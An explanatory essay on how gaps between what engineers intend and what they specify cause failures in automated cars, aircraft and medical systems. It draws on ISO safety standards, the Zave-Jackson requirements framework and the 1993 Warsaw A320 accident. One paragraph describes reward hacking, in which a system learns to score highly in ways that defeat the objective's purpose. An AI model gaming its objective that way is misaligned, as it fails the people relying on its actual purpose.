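# The gap between intended and specified functionality in cognitive cyber-physical systems, and how it leads to systemic failures

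## What is a cognitive cyber-physical system, and how is its safety specified?

In a cyber-physical system, software reads sensors, computes a response and moves physical parts. Anti-lock brakes are a simple example. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) defines a *cognitive* cyber-physical system as one that reaches higher levels of automation through perception, reasoning, learning and adaptation. Its examples include driverless cars, delivery drones, medical devices and traffic management systems, and *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) adds surgical robots and smart electricity grids. All of these systems make decisions that people used to make, in surroundings that nobody fully controls. Burton and McDermid avoid the word "autonomous" because it might suggest a system that changes its own goals, and they would exclude such systems from safety-related work in open surroundings.

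Engineers build such a system from a specification, an explicit statement of the behaviour they require, and check the finished product against it. However, they can write down only part of what they want. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) define the semantic gap as the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. This gap matters more in some machines than in others, and how a cognitive system turns sensor data into movement explains why.

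### From the street to the brakes

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 50 km/h, about 14 metres a second, when a person steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead. Burton and colleagues divide the car's task into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting.

The system senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser light), sometimes with help from digital maps or roadside transmitters. A camera produces pixel values and a radar records echoes, so the system has to infer from this data that a pedestrian is present. Each sensor also has its own weaknesses. Rueß and Burton mention lens flare that distorts a video image and manhole covers that produce spurious radar reflections. Manufacturers therefore fit several kinds of sensor and combine the results.

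Understanding turns that raw data into a model of the situation: where the car is and how it is moving, which objects surround it, what type each one is and where it is heading. Neural networks, which learn to classify objects from large numbers of examples, now do much of this. In the emergency braking system that Rueß and Burton use as their running example, the model might include the position of every nearby car and cyclist, a box marking its outline, and an arrow showing its motion.

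The decision software then uses the model and a goal, such as driving from A to B, to compute a course of action, which here should be braking. Finally, the car's actuators carry out the plan through the brakes, engine and steering. The situation changes, and the loop starts again with new sensor data.

The decision software relies entirely on the model, so a mistake in the model directly affects braking. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) describes the scene that a vehicle perceives as an "incomplete, inaccurate, uncertain and potentially erroneous" projection of the real one, and applies the same description to human drivers. Burton and colleagues give an example with invented figures. A network might assign a probability of 83% to the presence of a pedestrian in part of one video frame. In the next frame, which looks identical to a human, it might assign 26%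 to a person and 67% to a road sign. Software that planned from the second frame alone would have no basis for predicting a person in the lane, and the car would cover 7 of the 40 metres in half a second of that error. Throughout, the camera and computer would be working, and the code would be running exactly as its programmers wrote it.

### How engineers specify and check safety

Safety engineers had an established procedure for dangerous machines long before cars used neural networks. They first identify hazards, which are potential sources of harm, such as a car failing to slow for a person in its path or braking hard for no reason with traffic close behind. They then estimate the risk of each hazard by combining the probability of harm with its severity. The car industry aims for the absence of *unreasonable* risk rather than zero risk. This target depends on a value judgement, because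 ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral concepts.

The engineers derive a safety goal for the vehicle from each hazard and refine it into requirements for components. A requirement on the detector makes sense only together with a requirement on the brakes and an assumption about the road. For example, a car at 50 km/h that takes half a second to react covers 7 metres before it starts braking. If the detection software reports the pedestrian at 40 metres, 33 metres remain, and a gentle deceleration of about 3 m/s² will stop the car in time. If the software reports the pedestrian only at 20 metres, the car must decelerate at more than 7 m/s², which is a hard stop on dry asphalt and may be more than a wet road allows.

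Engineers also analyze how parts might fail. In failure modes and effects analysis, they start from a component and trace the consequences of its failure. In fault tree analysis, they start from an unwanted event and work back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Both methods require an existing model of the system's parts and the connections between them.

*Verification* checks whether a system meets its specification, and *validation* checks whether the specification is the right one. Much of what goes wrong in cognitive systems happens when a system meets a specification that is wrong. Suppose a car's detector is required to detect a pedestrian at 20 metres and manages 22 in every test, so it passes verification. On a wet road that permits a deceleration of only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs about 31 metres to stop, so it will hit the pedestrian even though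 it meets its requirements. Only validation could have revealed that the required detection distance was too short.

Rueß and Burton give the same distinction a compact mathematical form, though they do not present it as one. Let *S* be the set of states of the car and its surroundings that count as safe, the "safety envelope", and let *EB* be the emergency braking function. The safety condition is then

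*EB*(*S*) ⊆ *S*

which means that braking from any state inside the envelope leads to a state that is also inside it. Verifying the function means proving that this inclusion holds. The proof would have no bearing on whether the engineers drew *S* correctly. If they forgot that another car might be following closely, the proof can go through and the braking can still cause a collision from behind. Rueß and Burton are open about the condition on which their formula rests: that somebody can identify *S* to begin with.

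Burton and colleagues mention validation methods ranging from the systematic collection and review of requirements to field tests on a statistically representative sample of conditions. ISO defines validation more narrowly, as assurance, with sufficient confidence, that a system will meet its acceptance criteria, and gives as an example an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. Such a test is useful, but somebody has to choose the criterion and the roads, and they can make the same kind of mistake there as in the specification.

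The results go into a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Burton and colleagues write that the argument for an automated car must show that the driving function is safe under all conditions that meet the assumptions about its target domain, and must justify any remaining risk. Test reports and failure analyses support the individual steps of the argument. The assumptions also need support, because evidence gathered on dry roads cannot show that the car is safe on wet ones.

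According to Rueß and Burton, this procedure has traditionally relied on a human operator who can step in, behaviour regular enough to test, and a well-defined operating context. Certification bodies have also expected a correct and complete specification before operation begins. Rueß and Burton argue that none of this still holds for systems built on artificial intelligence. They call their paper a "thought outline" and concede that many of its claims still need substantiation, so this conclusion is better treated as a hypothesis than a finding, although the assumptions are easy to recognise in the procedure just described.

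### When a part breaks, and when nothing does

The car industry divides hazards between two international standards. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), or ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed memory chip in a brake controller or a software bug that makes the controller ignore a command. It also requires the safety case. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, deals with hazards that arise without such faults, such as the network mistaking the pedestrian for a road sign. Engineers shorten "safety of the intended functionality" to SOTIF.

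According to ISO's introduction to ISO 21448, the older standard, ISO 26262, assumes that a vehicle's intended functionality is safe and addresses faults that make the vehicle deviate from it. That assumption is reasonable for a power-steering motor, because engineers know well what the motor should do. A second standard became necessary because, for a car that must interpret a street, the safety of the intended functionality is the hardest thing to establish. The boundary between the two standards is not sharp. ISO acknowledges that one could interpret a shortcoming in the specification as a systematic fault, but it separates the two because they need different remedies. Foreseeable misuse by drivers falls under both standards, while attacks by hackers fall under a third.

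As of October 2026, both standards are current and ISO is revising both. The second edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018, and ISO is drafting the next version of its vocabulary. The first edition of ISO 21448 dates from June 2022. ISO's *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, the French catalogue entry for the second edition, listed it in June 2026 as a newly registered project, so a replacement is not imminent. The 2022 edition replaced a preliminary document from 2019 and extended the scope to every level of driving automation. Burton and colleagues' criticism that the SOTIF approach concentrated on driver assistance therefore no longer applies.

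The central term of ISO 21448 is *functional insufficiency*, a shortcoming in the specification or in technical performance that can contribute to hazardous behaviour even though no component is broken. ISO's example of a specification shortcoming is an adaptive cruise control whose required following distance is incompletely defined, so the car drives too close to the vehicle in front. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on analysing errors in driving automation, gives an object detector that misses too many obstacles as an example of a performance shortcoming.

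An insufficiency can have no effect for a long time, until a *triggering condition*, a specific circumstance in operation, sets off a hazardous reaction. ISO describes a car on a highway whose emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The detector's poor accuracy is the insufficiency, and the circumstance that confused it, perhaps the angle of the sign on a bend, is the triggering condition. Under the standard, engineers look for such conditions and deal with each one they find by changing the design or restricting where the system may operate. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) summarises the method as reducing the class of unknown hazardous scenarios until no unreasonable risk remains.

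*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that these definitions are circular: ISO defines hazardous behaviour in terms of insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and defines both of those in terms of hazardous behaviour. In practice, an engineer cannot tell from a specification alone that it is insufficient. She also has to know of some hazardous behaviour and a circumstance that would cause it. ISO allows her to call an insufficiency "potential" while she is still investigating, but she cannot apply even that label if nobody has thought of the circumstance.

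"Intended functionality" has two meanings, which causes more confusion. ISO 21448 defines it as "specified functionality", so under that definition there can be no gap between the intended and the specified. Burton and colleagues use a broader meaning that includes implicit wishes never written into the specification, and the idea of a semantic gap depends on this broader meaning. ISO does warn in a note that the behaviour a developer specifies might not match what the driver expects.

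### Where the system may drive, and who is watching

The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to function, such as types of road, weather and speed. Burton and colleagues give the example of a system restricted to certain stretches of highway in limited weather, with no overtaking. ISO adds that "designed" here means "specified", so the ODD, like any written description, can leave out something that turns out to matter.

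Inside its domain a system may do nearly all of the driving or only part of it. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering society SAE International, sorts the possibilities into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation, with no restriction on the domain). The April 2021 revision appears to be the latest. Most of the disputes about responsibility concern the levels in the middle:

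| Level | Steering, accelerating, braking | Watching the road and responding | Fallback when the system cannot continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | A user who is ready to take over |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System |

The levels describe the roles assigned to the driver and the system, not how they actually behave. A driver who stops watching the road while a Level 2 system steers still has all of the driver's duties, and the system remains at Level 2. A level applies to whichever feature is switched on, so one car can operate at different levels during a single trip. Automatic emergency braking has no level because it intervenes only for a moment, but ISO 21448 still covers it.

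An inattentive driver matters a great deal in hazard analysis because he does not correct the system when it misbehaves. ISO calls his behaviour *indirect misuse*, since it does not cause the misbehaviour. *Direct misuse*, such as switching on a highway system in a city where it cannot recognise a stop sign, can itself be a triggering condition.

An ISO example uses most of these terms. A car has a Level 2 highway assistant and a camera that monitors the driver's attention. A condition on the road activates an insufficiency in the car's perception, and the car takes a wrong path. The driver is not paying attention and does not correct it. The camera should detect the inattention, but another condition has activated an insufficiency in the camera too, so it does not alert the driver. Harm requires both insufficiencies and the driver's inattention, because an attentive driver could have steered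 back and a working alert might have roused an inattentive one in time. The accident resulted from interactions among the road, the software and the driver rather than from a broken part, which is what Burton and McDermid mean by a systemic failure.

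## What is the gap between intended and specified functionality?

Engineers could prevent many accidents like the one in ISO's highway example if their specification covered everything they wanted from the car. It does not because, according to Burton and colleagues' full definition of the semantic gap, the intentions are "implicit and ambiguous" and more diverse than the "explicit and concrete" specification. Someone who asks for a car that drives considerately has expressed a real intention that bears on thousands of situations, but engineers can't test a car against it until somebody turns "considerately" into distances, speeds and rules of priority. That translation will probably lose part of the meaning.

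Burton and colleagues take their wording from *How to Reach Complete Safety Requirement Refinement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Bergenhem, Johansson and colleagues, 2015), which deals with the step-by-step refinement of safety requirements under ISO 26262. Bergenhem and colleagues argue that automated driving makes it harder to show, in each phase of the standard's lifecycle, that the requirements are complete and correct, because the systems are more complex and part of the driving task is defined only implicitly. They call this an *increasing* semantic gap, which implies that there was already a smaller one. *Defining Autonomous Functions Using Iterative Hazard Analysis and Requirements Refinement* suggests why the smaller gap did less harm: under the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, the driver was responsible for anything outside the functions that the engineers had defined.

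Bergenhem and colleagues propose refining requirements in more steps and amending ISO 26262 to prescribe the extra levels. Smaller steps are easier to check, so this should help engineers catch anything lost between one written requirement and the next, but it cannot recover an intention that nobody wrote into the top-level requirements.

Burton and colleagues trace the gap to three root causes. The first is that the environment is complex and unpredictable. A city street, for example, keeps changing after the car goes on sale. The second is that the system itself is complex and unpredictable, especially if it learns. The third is that people hand over more and more decisions to the system, including judgements that nobody had to spell out while a person was making them. For these reasons, Burton and colleagues expect engineers to keep amending the specification after deployment. They also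 concede that matching a specification to what people intend was already a general problem in complex systems, and software engineers had worked out a precise way to describe it.

### Three descriptions and one deduction

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that works out what a system should do. Pamela Zave recounts that she and Michael Jackson built their framework for it on ideas he had developed over many years, and that it reached its mature form in their paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" in January 1997. The framework keeps three descriptions apart:

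- *R*, the requirement, is a condition in the world that the customer wants the machine to bring about.
- *K*, the domain knowledge, is what holds in the world regardless of the machine.
- *S*, the specification, is how the machine must behave at the points where it meets the world, meaning its sensor inputs and its outputs.

The engineers then have to show that

*K*, *S* ⊢ *R*

which means that *R* follows from *K* and *S* together, with no further facts about the world. (This *S* has nothing to do with the safety envelope that Rueß and Burton call *S*.) The same scheme appears, with the letter *E* in place of *K*, in Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, where he works it out on a lift.

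The customer wants a rising lift to stop level with the chosen floor. The control computer cannot observe the car's position directly, but it can switch the motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor. *K* relates the sensor and the motor to the car's position. The sensor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it, and a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor switches off. *S* can therefore be to run the motor upwards until the sensor at the chosen floor comes on, then switch the motor off. If the motor switches off as soon as the sensor comes on, the car stops 0.25 inches too low. If the customer accepts an error of 0.25 inches either way, *R* follows from *K* and *S*, and the computer has half an inch of travel in which to react.

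Suppose the brake wears and the car coasts for 12 inches instead of 8. It will halt 3.75 inches above the floor and passengers will trip. The computer is still doing exactly what *S* requires, and the deduction is still valid, but *K* has become false. Jackson points out that *K* has to describe the environment as it will be once the machine is running. That can be very hard to predict, and he gives traffic patterns and human habits as notorious examples.

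An engineer might also make a mistake in the deduction. Suppose she adds a half-second delay after the sensor comes on, to filter out false signals. At 20 inches a second, the car would travel 10 inches in that time and stop almost 10 inches too high. Here *K* is true and *R* is what the customer wanted, but *S* does not guarantee *R*. This error is the easiest to find, because a colleague could catch it by checking the three descriptions on paper.

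The most awkward error is an *R* that omits part of what the customer intended. The formula *K*, *S* ⊢ *R* doesn't include that intention, so working on the formula cannot reveal the omission. The customer wanted people to get in and out of the lift safely, but *R* covered only where the car stops. If nobody wrote down that the doors must stay shut until the car has stopped, the engineers can complete their proof and still deliver a dangerous lift.

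Engineers build from *S*, so the semantic gap in Burton and colleagues' sense is best understood as the distance between the intention and *S*. All three errors widen it, and each needs a different check. Engineers can test the deduction by logic alone, but they can test *K* only by observing the world and *R* only by asking people. The scheme is still in use. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler teach it to students as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula" in *A reference model for requirements engineering* (2023). *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a literature survey, draws on Zave and Jackson and concludes that checking requirements depends heavily on knowledge of the domain.

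The examples that can be formalised reliably tend to be small. In a conference talk, Jackson (2015) used a coin-operated barrier for visitors to a zoo, and noted that this problem world is closed and reliably formalisable. A lift shaft is nearly as easy to formalise, but a runway in a thunderstorm is much harder.

### Warsaw, 14 September 1993

A Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt was approaching Warsaw in a thunderstorm. The crew of an earlier flight had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and the control tower warned the A320's crew about it. The pilot followed the flight manual and increased the approach speed, according to the official *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) by the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw.

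An A320 slows down on a runway using spoilers (panels on the wings that destroy lift), thrust reversers (which direct the engines' thrust forwards) and wheel brakes. *Reliability requirements*, a textbook extract by O'Reilly, explains that reverse thrust in the air would be catastrophic. The designers therefore had the aircraft's computers block it until the aircraft had landed, so they had to specify how a computer should recognise a landing. *Analysis of a Technical Description of the Airbus A320 Braking System* (Ladkin, 1995) quotes the operating manual's conditions for reverse thrust. One of them is a signal that the main landing gear has compressed, as its shock-absorbing struts normally do when they take the aircraft's weight.

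The landing was very light. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-211 D-AIPN, Tuesday 14 September 1993* reports that the right main gear touched down 770 metres past the start of the runway and the left gear at 1,525 metres, nine seconds later. In between, the aircraft covered about 84 metres of wet runway every second. The pilot tried the wheel brakes soon after the right gear touched down, and when they did not work he asked the other pilot to help.

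According to the text of the report hosted by the University of Bielefeld, the computers unlocked the spoilers and the reversers when the left gear touched down and its strut compressed, and the spoilers rose to their full angle of 50 degrees. The wheel brakes had a different condition for detecting a landing. They needed the wheels to be turning at the equivalent of 72 knots (about 133 km/h), and they began to work only about four seconds later. The runway had a layer of water on it, which can keep a wheel from spinning up. The aircraft ran off the end, hit an earth bank and caught fire. Two of the 70 people on board died.

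In Zave and Jackson's scheme, and leaving out conditions such as the position of the thrust levers, the logic for the spoilers and reversers comes to this:

- *R*: the devices are available if and only if the aircraft has landed.
- *K*: the aircraft has landed if and only if the struts have compressed.
- *S*: the computers make the devices available if and only if the struts have compressed.

*R* follows from *K* and *S*. But for nine seconds the aircraft was rolling along a runway with its left strut extended, so *K* was false. The computers satisfied *S*, but *R* failed. The same three lines describe the wheel brakes if wheels turning at 72 knots replace compressed struts. For the brakes, *K* stayed false for about four seconds longer. According to the textbook extract, too, the braking software worked as specified, and the inquiry found no errors in the control system.

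Only one half of *K* was false, the assumption that an aircraft on the ground always has compressed struts. Compressed struts do show that an aircraft is on the ground, so the logic still prevented reverse thrust in the air. A fast landing makes compression less likely because the wings are still carrying much of the weight. Spoilers remove that lift and press the wheels onto the runway, but here they could not deploy until the weight was already on the wheels. The manual's advice to fly faster in windshear and the logic for recognising a landing were each reasonable, but together they made the delay more likely.

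The false assumption explains why braking started late, but the accident also involved the speed, the water and the earth bank. Höhl and Ladkin (1997) analysed the official report's causal reasoning and found that its conclusions leave out some fundamental causal factors in its own text, so readers should be careful about taking any single cause from it. Ladkin had also found the manual's description of the braking system imprecise and incomplete. For example, according to the manual, the spoilers extend at "MLG touch down" (main landing gear touchdown), but a pilot could not tell from that phrase alone whether one wheel on the runway was enough.

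This braking system used no machine learning. Its logic was a short list of conditions joined by "and" and "or". Burton and colleagues emphasise learning systems, but the root causes they identify were present at Warsaw in a milder form. The weather produced a landing that did not fit the logic, several sensible rules interacted badly, and a computer had taken over the decision of whether the pilots could brake. Ladkin describes the pilot of such an aircraft as "one more computer user". The gap can therefore exist without machine learning, though machine learning may well make it larger and harder to see.

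### Problems that look similar

A *coding bug* is a failure of the program to satisfy *S*. A programmer can repair it without knowing anything about runways. Jackson's example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose failures he attributes to fairly straightforward programming errors. *Engineering and Software Engineering* describes Edsger Dijkstra's 1989 proposal to keep programming strictly separate from concerns about the world by putting a formal specification between the two. The essay rejects the proposal because developers of a radiotherapy system must concern themselves with how staff position and restrain patients and with what the radiologists do. Dijkstra could reply that at Warsaw the programmers did their job and whoever chose the specification did not. That is true, but his proposal gives no method for choosing the specification, which is the harder job.

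Bugs and gaps can be hard to tell apart when the specification uses an undefined word. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator was responding to the current in the electromagnet that moved the valve, not to the valve's position. Jackson classes this as a wrongly implemented requirement, yet he traces the mistake to the lack of any explicit statement of what "shut" referred to. Whoever designed the indicator had to decide what the word meant, and chose something easy to measure.

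A *sensor limitation* is a limit on what the hardware can detect. Burton and McDermid class it as technical uncertainty, separate from uncertainty about the specification. Engineers who know about the limit can include it in *K* and design around it, or accept that the requirement cannot be met. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. This requirement is easy to understand and formalise, but ordinary lift equipment cannot tell one passenger from another, so no *S* could satisfy it. A sensor limitation becomes part of a semantic gap when *S* relies on the sensor for something it cannot do. The strut sensors at Warsaw had no such limitation. The left strut really had not compressed far enough, so more accurate sensors would have given the same reading.

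At Warsaw, the aircraft's actual state also differed from the state its computers had calculated. Engineers sometimes call this kind of mismatch a *cyber-physical gap*, and Burton and McDermid also class it as technical uncertainty. The mismatch lasted nine seconds, but the semantic gap that caused it had existed since the designers settled the logic. Either gap can occur without the other, since a broken sensor can give a computer false information even when the specification is faultless. Conversely, the adaptive cruise control in ISO's example would follow too closely even with perfect information about the traffic.

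The last related concept is *reward hacking*, in which a system learns to score highly on an objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. Burton and colleagues mention it only in passing, as a technical limitation, but their medical example shows how similar it is to the semantic gap. The AI Clinician is a program that advises on intensive care treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors intend to treat and cure the patient. The program's designers expressed this as choosing actions that will probably move the patient towards higher-scoring states, out of 750 possible states. Burton and colleagues locate the gap in that translation, so it would exist even if the program never found a way to abuse the score. In reward hacking, the training process also searches for high scores, which makes it more likely to find cases where a high score doesn't serve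 the purpose. The error at Warsaw, by contrast, had no effect until an unusual landing exposed it.

### What if nobody has decided what they want?

We have assumed so far that there is an intention that the specification can fail to capture. In many cases this is doubtful, and then it is unclear what the specification should be compared with.

Sometimes the people involved disagree about what a system should do. Doctors can use intravenous fluids or drugs called vasopressors to raise the blood pressure of a patient with sepsis, and Burton and colleagues report a continuing debate about how much to rely on each. Doctors have traditionally favoured fluids, but some evidence suggests that large volumes increase mortality. The AI Clinician generally recommends more vasopressors and less fluid than patients received. Its advice differs from what some doctors would want but may be close to what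 others would want, so there is no single intention to measure it against.

In other cases nobody has formed an intention. Burton and colleagues describe a car that meets an obstacle in its lane and can pass it only by illegally crossing a solid line. Human drivers often cross the line, and a car that rigidly obeys the rule may surprise the driver behind and cause a rear-end collision. People have not agreed on what an automated car should do. Ordinary words can be vague too. Airline staff talk about flights all day, but Jackson asks whether a cancelled flight is still a flight, and whether two aircraft can fly the same shuttle flight at once. The staff may have no answer because they have never needed one. According to *What are requirements?*, a textbook chapter, describing a problem separately from its solution is a good idea but impossible in practice for most systems. If so, people work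 out what they want partly by considering possible solutions.

A sceptic could conclude that the semantic gap is a product of hindsight. After an accident, people agree that the system should have behaved differently, and then describe this agreement as an intention they had all along.

One reply is that general intentions cover cases nobody has imagined. Perhaps no designer pictured an A320 rolling for nine seconds on one leg, but the pilot's first reaction was to brake, and it is hard to think of an engineer who, told of that landing beforehand, would have wanted the brakes to stay off. The reply seems right for the nine seconds, but it is less clear for the first half-second after one wheel touches, when the aircraft might bounce back into the air. The designers wanted the aircraft to be able to stop and to rule out reverse thrust in flight, and during that half-second these aims conflict.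 So the reply works only for cases people would readily agree on once they saw them, and not for those where their general intentions conflict.

Jackson's own answer is more modest. He accepts that the physical world will always produce hard cases and asks engineers to limit the uncertainty to an acceptable level. For each basic term, they should write a *designation*, an informal rule for recognising what the term refers to. The rule has to be good enough for the world the system will operate in during its lifetime. "*b* is a bird" may do for a children's zoo, though not for the study of evolution. Designations also partly answer the worry about hindsight. If engineers write down beforehand what counts as "landed", an investigator can compare that rule with what happened, and nobody can later claim that it depends on what "landing" means. But engineers need to know roughly which cases will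 come up, and that is much harder for an open road than for a zoo.

Burton and colleagues propose a procedure called *reflective equilibrium*, which they take from moral and political philosophy, especially from John Rawls. People compare their judgements about particular cases with their general principles and adjust both until they fit together. Burton and colleagues would use it in the design phase, mainly to clarify moral responsibility, but they also want acceptance of the safety case to depend on it, with representatives from as many stakeholder groups as possible. Relying on this procedure means conceding a good deal to the sceptic, because in a contested case the group would be creating an intention rather than discovering one. That may be enough for engineering purposes, since there would then be an intention that the specification could fail to capture. But a group in another country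 might reach a different result, and Burton and colleagues themselves expect attitudes to acceptable safety to vary between countries. A group also can't deliberate about a scenario that none of its members has thought of.

These replies save the concept, but for a narrower range of cases than its definition suggests. Strictly, there is a gap when people have an intention, or would agree on one as soon as they saw the case, and the specification departs from it. Where people disagree, a better term is Burton and McDermid's *specification uncertainty*, whose sources include competing objectives and stakeholders' different definitions of tolerable risk. Burton and McDermid link this uncertainty closely to the semantic gap, but the distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Engineers can close a gap by correcting the specification, whereas a disagreement about sepsis or solid lines needs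 somebody with the authority to settle it. If nobody does, the car behind the obstacle will still either wait or cross the line, and whoever wrote the software or selected its training data will have made the choice.

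## Why can an open environment not be fully specified?

Even if everyone agreed on how an automated car should behave, its engineers would still have to specify that behaviour for streets they have never seen. Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019), in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, call such surroundings an *open context*. An open context has infinitely many characteristics and possible interactions, it keeps developing after the product's release, and nobody can describe it in a formally complete way. Burton and colleagues call a complete specification of an open context "very difficult, if not impossible", but for city driving they say without qualification that nobody can completely specify the operating environment.

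Both statements rest on four premises: the environment varies in more relevant ways than anyone can list, it changes after the system is released, it reacts to the system, and nobody can predict the system's behaviour from its parts.

### One rule and a million situations

The rule "give way to pedestrians at a crossing" works well for someone who is already walking across. But when a pedestrian is waiting at a red light, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the car priority and lets it pass at normal speed, so the rule needs an exception for red lights. If the pedestrian steps out anyway while the car still has room to stop, the car must brake, so the exception needs its own exception. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the paper does not hold the car responsible for the collision, though everyone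 would presumably still want it to brake.

Other exceptions have nothing to do with the crossing. A police officer may wave the car through. A fire engine may come up behind with its siren on, in which case the Virginia rule summarised in *NeuroSTAR* (2026) requires drivers to move to the nearest edge of the road, clear of any intersection, and stop. The woman on the kerb may only be waiting for a friend. Each amendment also adds terms that need their own rules. "Room to stop", for instance, depends on the tyres, the slope and how wet the road is.

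An engineer might give up on exceptions and try to list the situations instead. Ten attributes, with a few values each, make a modest start:

| Attribute | Values | Number of values | Combinations so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | day, dusk, lit night, unlit night | 4 | 4 |
| Weather | clear, rain, snowfall, fog, strong wind | 5 | 20 |
| Road surface | dry, wet, snowy, icy | 4 | 80 |
| Crossing | zebra, traffic lights, central island, unmarked | 4 | 320 |
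| Person | adult, child, wheelchair user, person with a pram, person pushing a bicycle, group | 6 | 1,920 |
| Movement | waiting, walking, running, hesitating, turning back | 5 | 9,600 |
| Obstructed view | none, parked car, bus | 3 | 28,800 |
| Traffic ahead | none, moving, queuing | 3 | 86,400 |
| Traffic behind | none, distant, close | 3 | 259,200 |
| Car's speed | five bands | 5 | 1,296,000 |

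Simulating every situation on the list, at one a minute, would take 900 days. Adding a second pedestrian, with their own type and movement, would multiply the number of situations by 30, to almost 39 million. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) calls this growth a "combinatorial explosion".

The 39 million combinations do not by themselves show that an open environment cannot be fully specified, because the number is finite, some combinations hardly ever occur, and many call for the same response. The more serious problem is that the table is missing rows, and nobody can say how many. Engineers also cannot settle which attributes are relevant before they start, because, as Poddey and colleagues point out, relevance depends on the design. For example, metal structures beside the road may matter to a car with radar, and heat radiation may not matter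 until somebody fits a sensor that responds to it.

### A road that changes and reacts

Even a complete table would go out of date. One drawn up before electric scooters became common would have no entry for a person who stands upright and travels at 20 km/h. Engineers can add a row for scooters, but changes that the cars themselves cause are harder to keep up with. If pedestrians learn that driverless cars always stop, some may begin to step out with less warning, which would make data collected before the cars' launch misleading.

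*Safety, Complexity, and Automated Driving* (Burton, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) treats this adaptation as *self-organisation*, in which people and machines form a larger system without anyone directing it. Its other example is traffic that parts for an ambulance at a busy junction. The premise is plausible, but its importance is unknown because the paper gives no measurements of how people adapt to automated cars.

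Adaptation also makes it unclear where the system ends. Someone analysing a car's brakes can treat its sensors, computers and actuators as the system, but someone analysing a taxi service has to include other road users, the emergency services and the road itself. McDermid, Burton and colleagues (2021), in *Safer Complex Systems*, stress that analysts choose where to draw the boundary, and a requirement can easily fall outside it. On British smart motorways, a red X above a lane tells drivers to leave it. In 2021, Burton and colleagues noted that the regulations for automated lane-keeping systems neither addressed these signs nor required a car to be able to change lanes. A car could therefore meet every regulation for its own system and still be unable to obey a red X.

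### Behaviour that the parts do not reveal

The fourth premise is about the system itself. McDermid and colleagues call a system *complex* if some of its behaviour is *emergent*, meaning it arises from interactions between the parts and nobody could predict it from knowledge of the parts and their interactions alone. Complexity in this sense has little to do with size. One of their examples is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules about their neighbours.

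The Game of Life fits the definition awkwardly, because its rules determine every step and anyone who knows them can compute what happens next. People generally can't predict the later patterns without working through the steps, though. Emergence in this sense is a reason to run simulations, but it doesn't show that a specification is impossible. McDermid and colleagues seem to accept something close to this, since they write that observation, and to an extent simulation, is often the only way to learn how a complex system will react.

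Stop-start traffic on a motorway is a more practical example. Suppose one driver slows by 2 km/h, and every driver behind reacts a little late and so slows by 10% more than the car in front. The fortieth car back would slow by about 90 km/h, so in traffic moving at that speed it would stop. If each driver instead slowed by 5% less than the car in front, the fortieth would slow by a quarter of a kilometre per hour, too little to notice. The figures are invented, but they illustrate two common features of complex systems. One is *non-linearity*: the same small disturbance can fade away or stop the traffic, depending on the state of the traffic. The other is a *tipping point*, reached here when drivers begin to slow by more than the car in front. An engineer who tested an automated car behind a single other vehicle would see only slightly sharp braking, not the jam it can cause further back.

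### Rules that cover infinitely many cases

All four premises count against a specification that lists situations, but engineers can write general rules instead. The one rule "Stay at least two metres from every obstacle" applies to infinitely many obstacles, including kinds nobody has invented yet. Such rules are the best reply to the argument from complexity, and *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) develops this reply in detail for driving.

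Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye built RSS from five common-sense rules. A car should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It should be careful where visibility is poor, and it should avoid any accident it can without causing another. They then expressed these rules mathematically. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) explains that each RSS rule combines a condition on the traffic with a *proper response*, which the car must carry out when the condition is about to fail.

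For a car following another in the same lane, the condition is a minimum distance:

*d* = max{0, *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)² / 2*b*ᵣ − *v*ₓ² / 2*b*ₓ}

The rear car travels at speed *v*ᵣ and the front car at *v*ₓ. The rear car takes time *ρ* to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to *a*. It then brakes at *b*ᵣ or harder, while the front car brakes at *b*ₓ at most. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the distance the front car needs to stop.

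Koopman and colleagues work out values for two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of half a second and an acceleration of up to 0.3 g, where 1 g is about 9.8 m/s². If the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more and the front car at no more than 0.7 g, the four terms are 12.5 + 0.4 + 59.5 − 45.5 = 26.9 metres.

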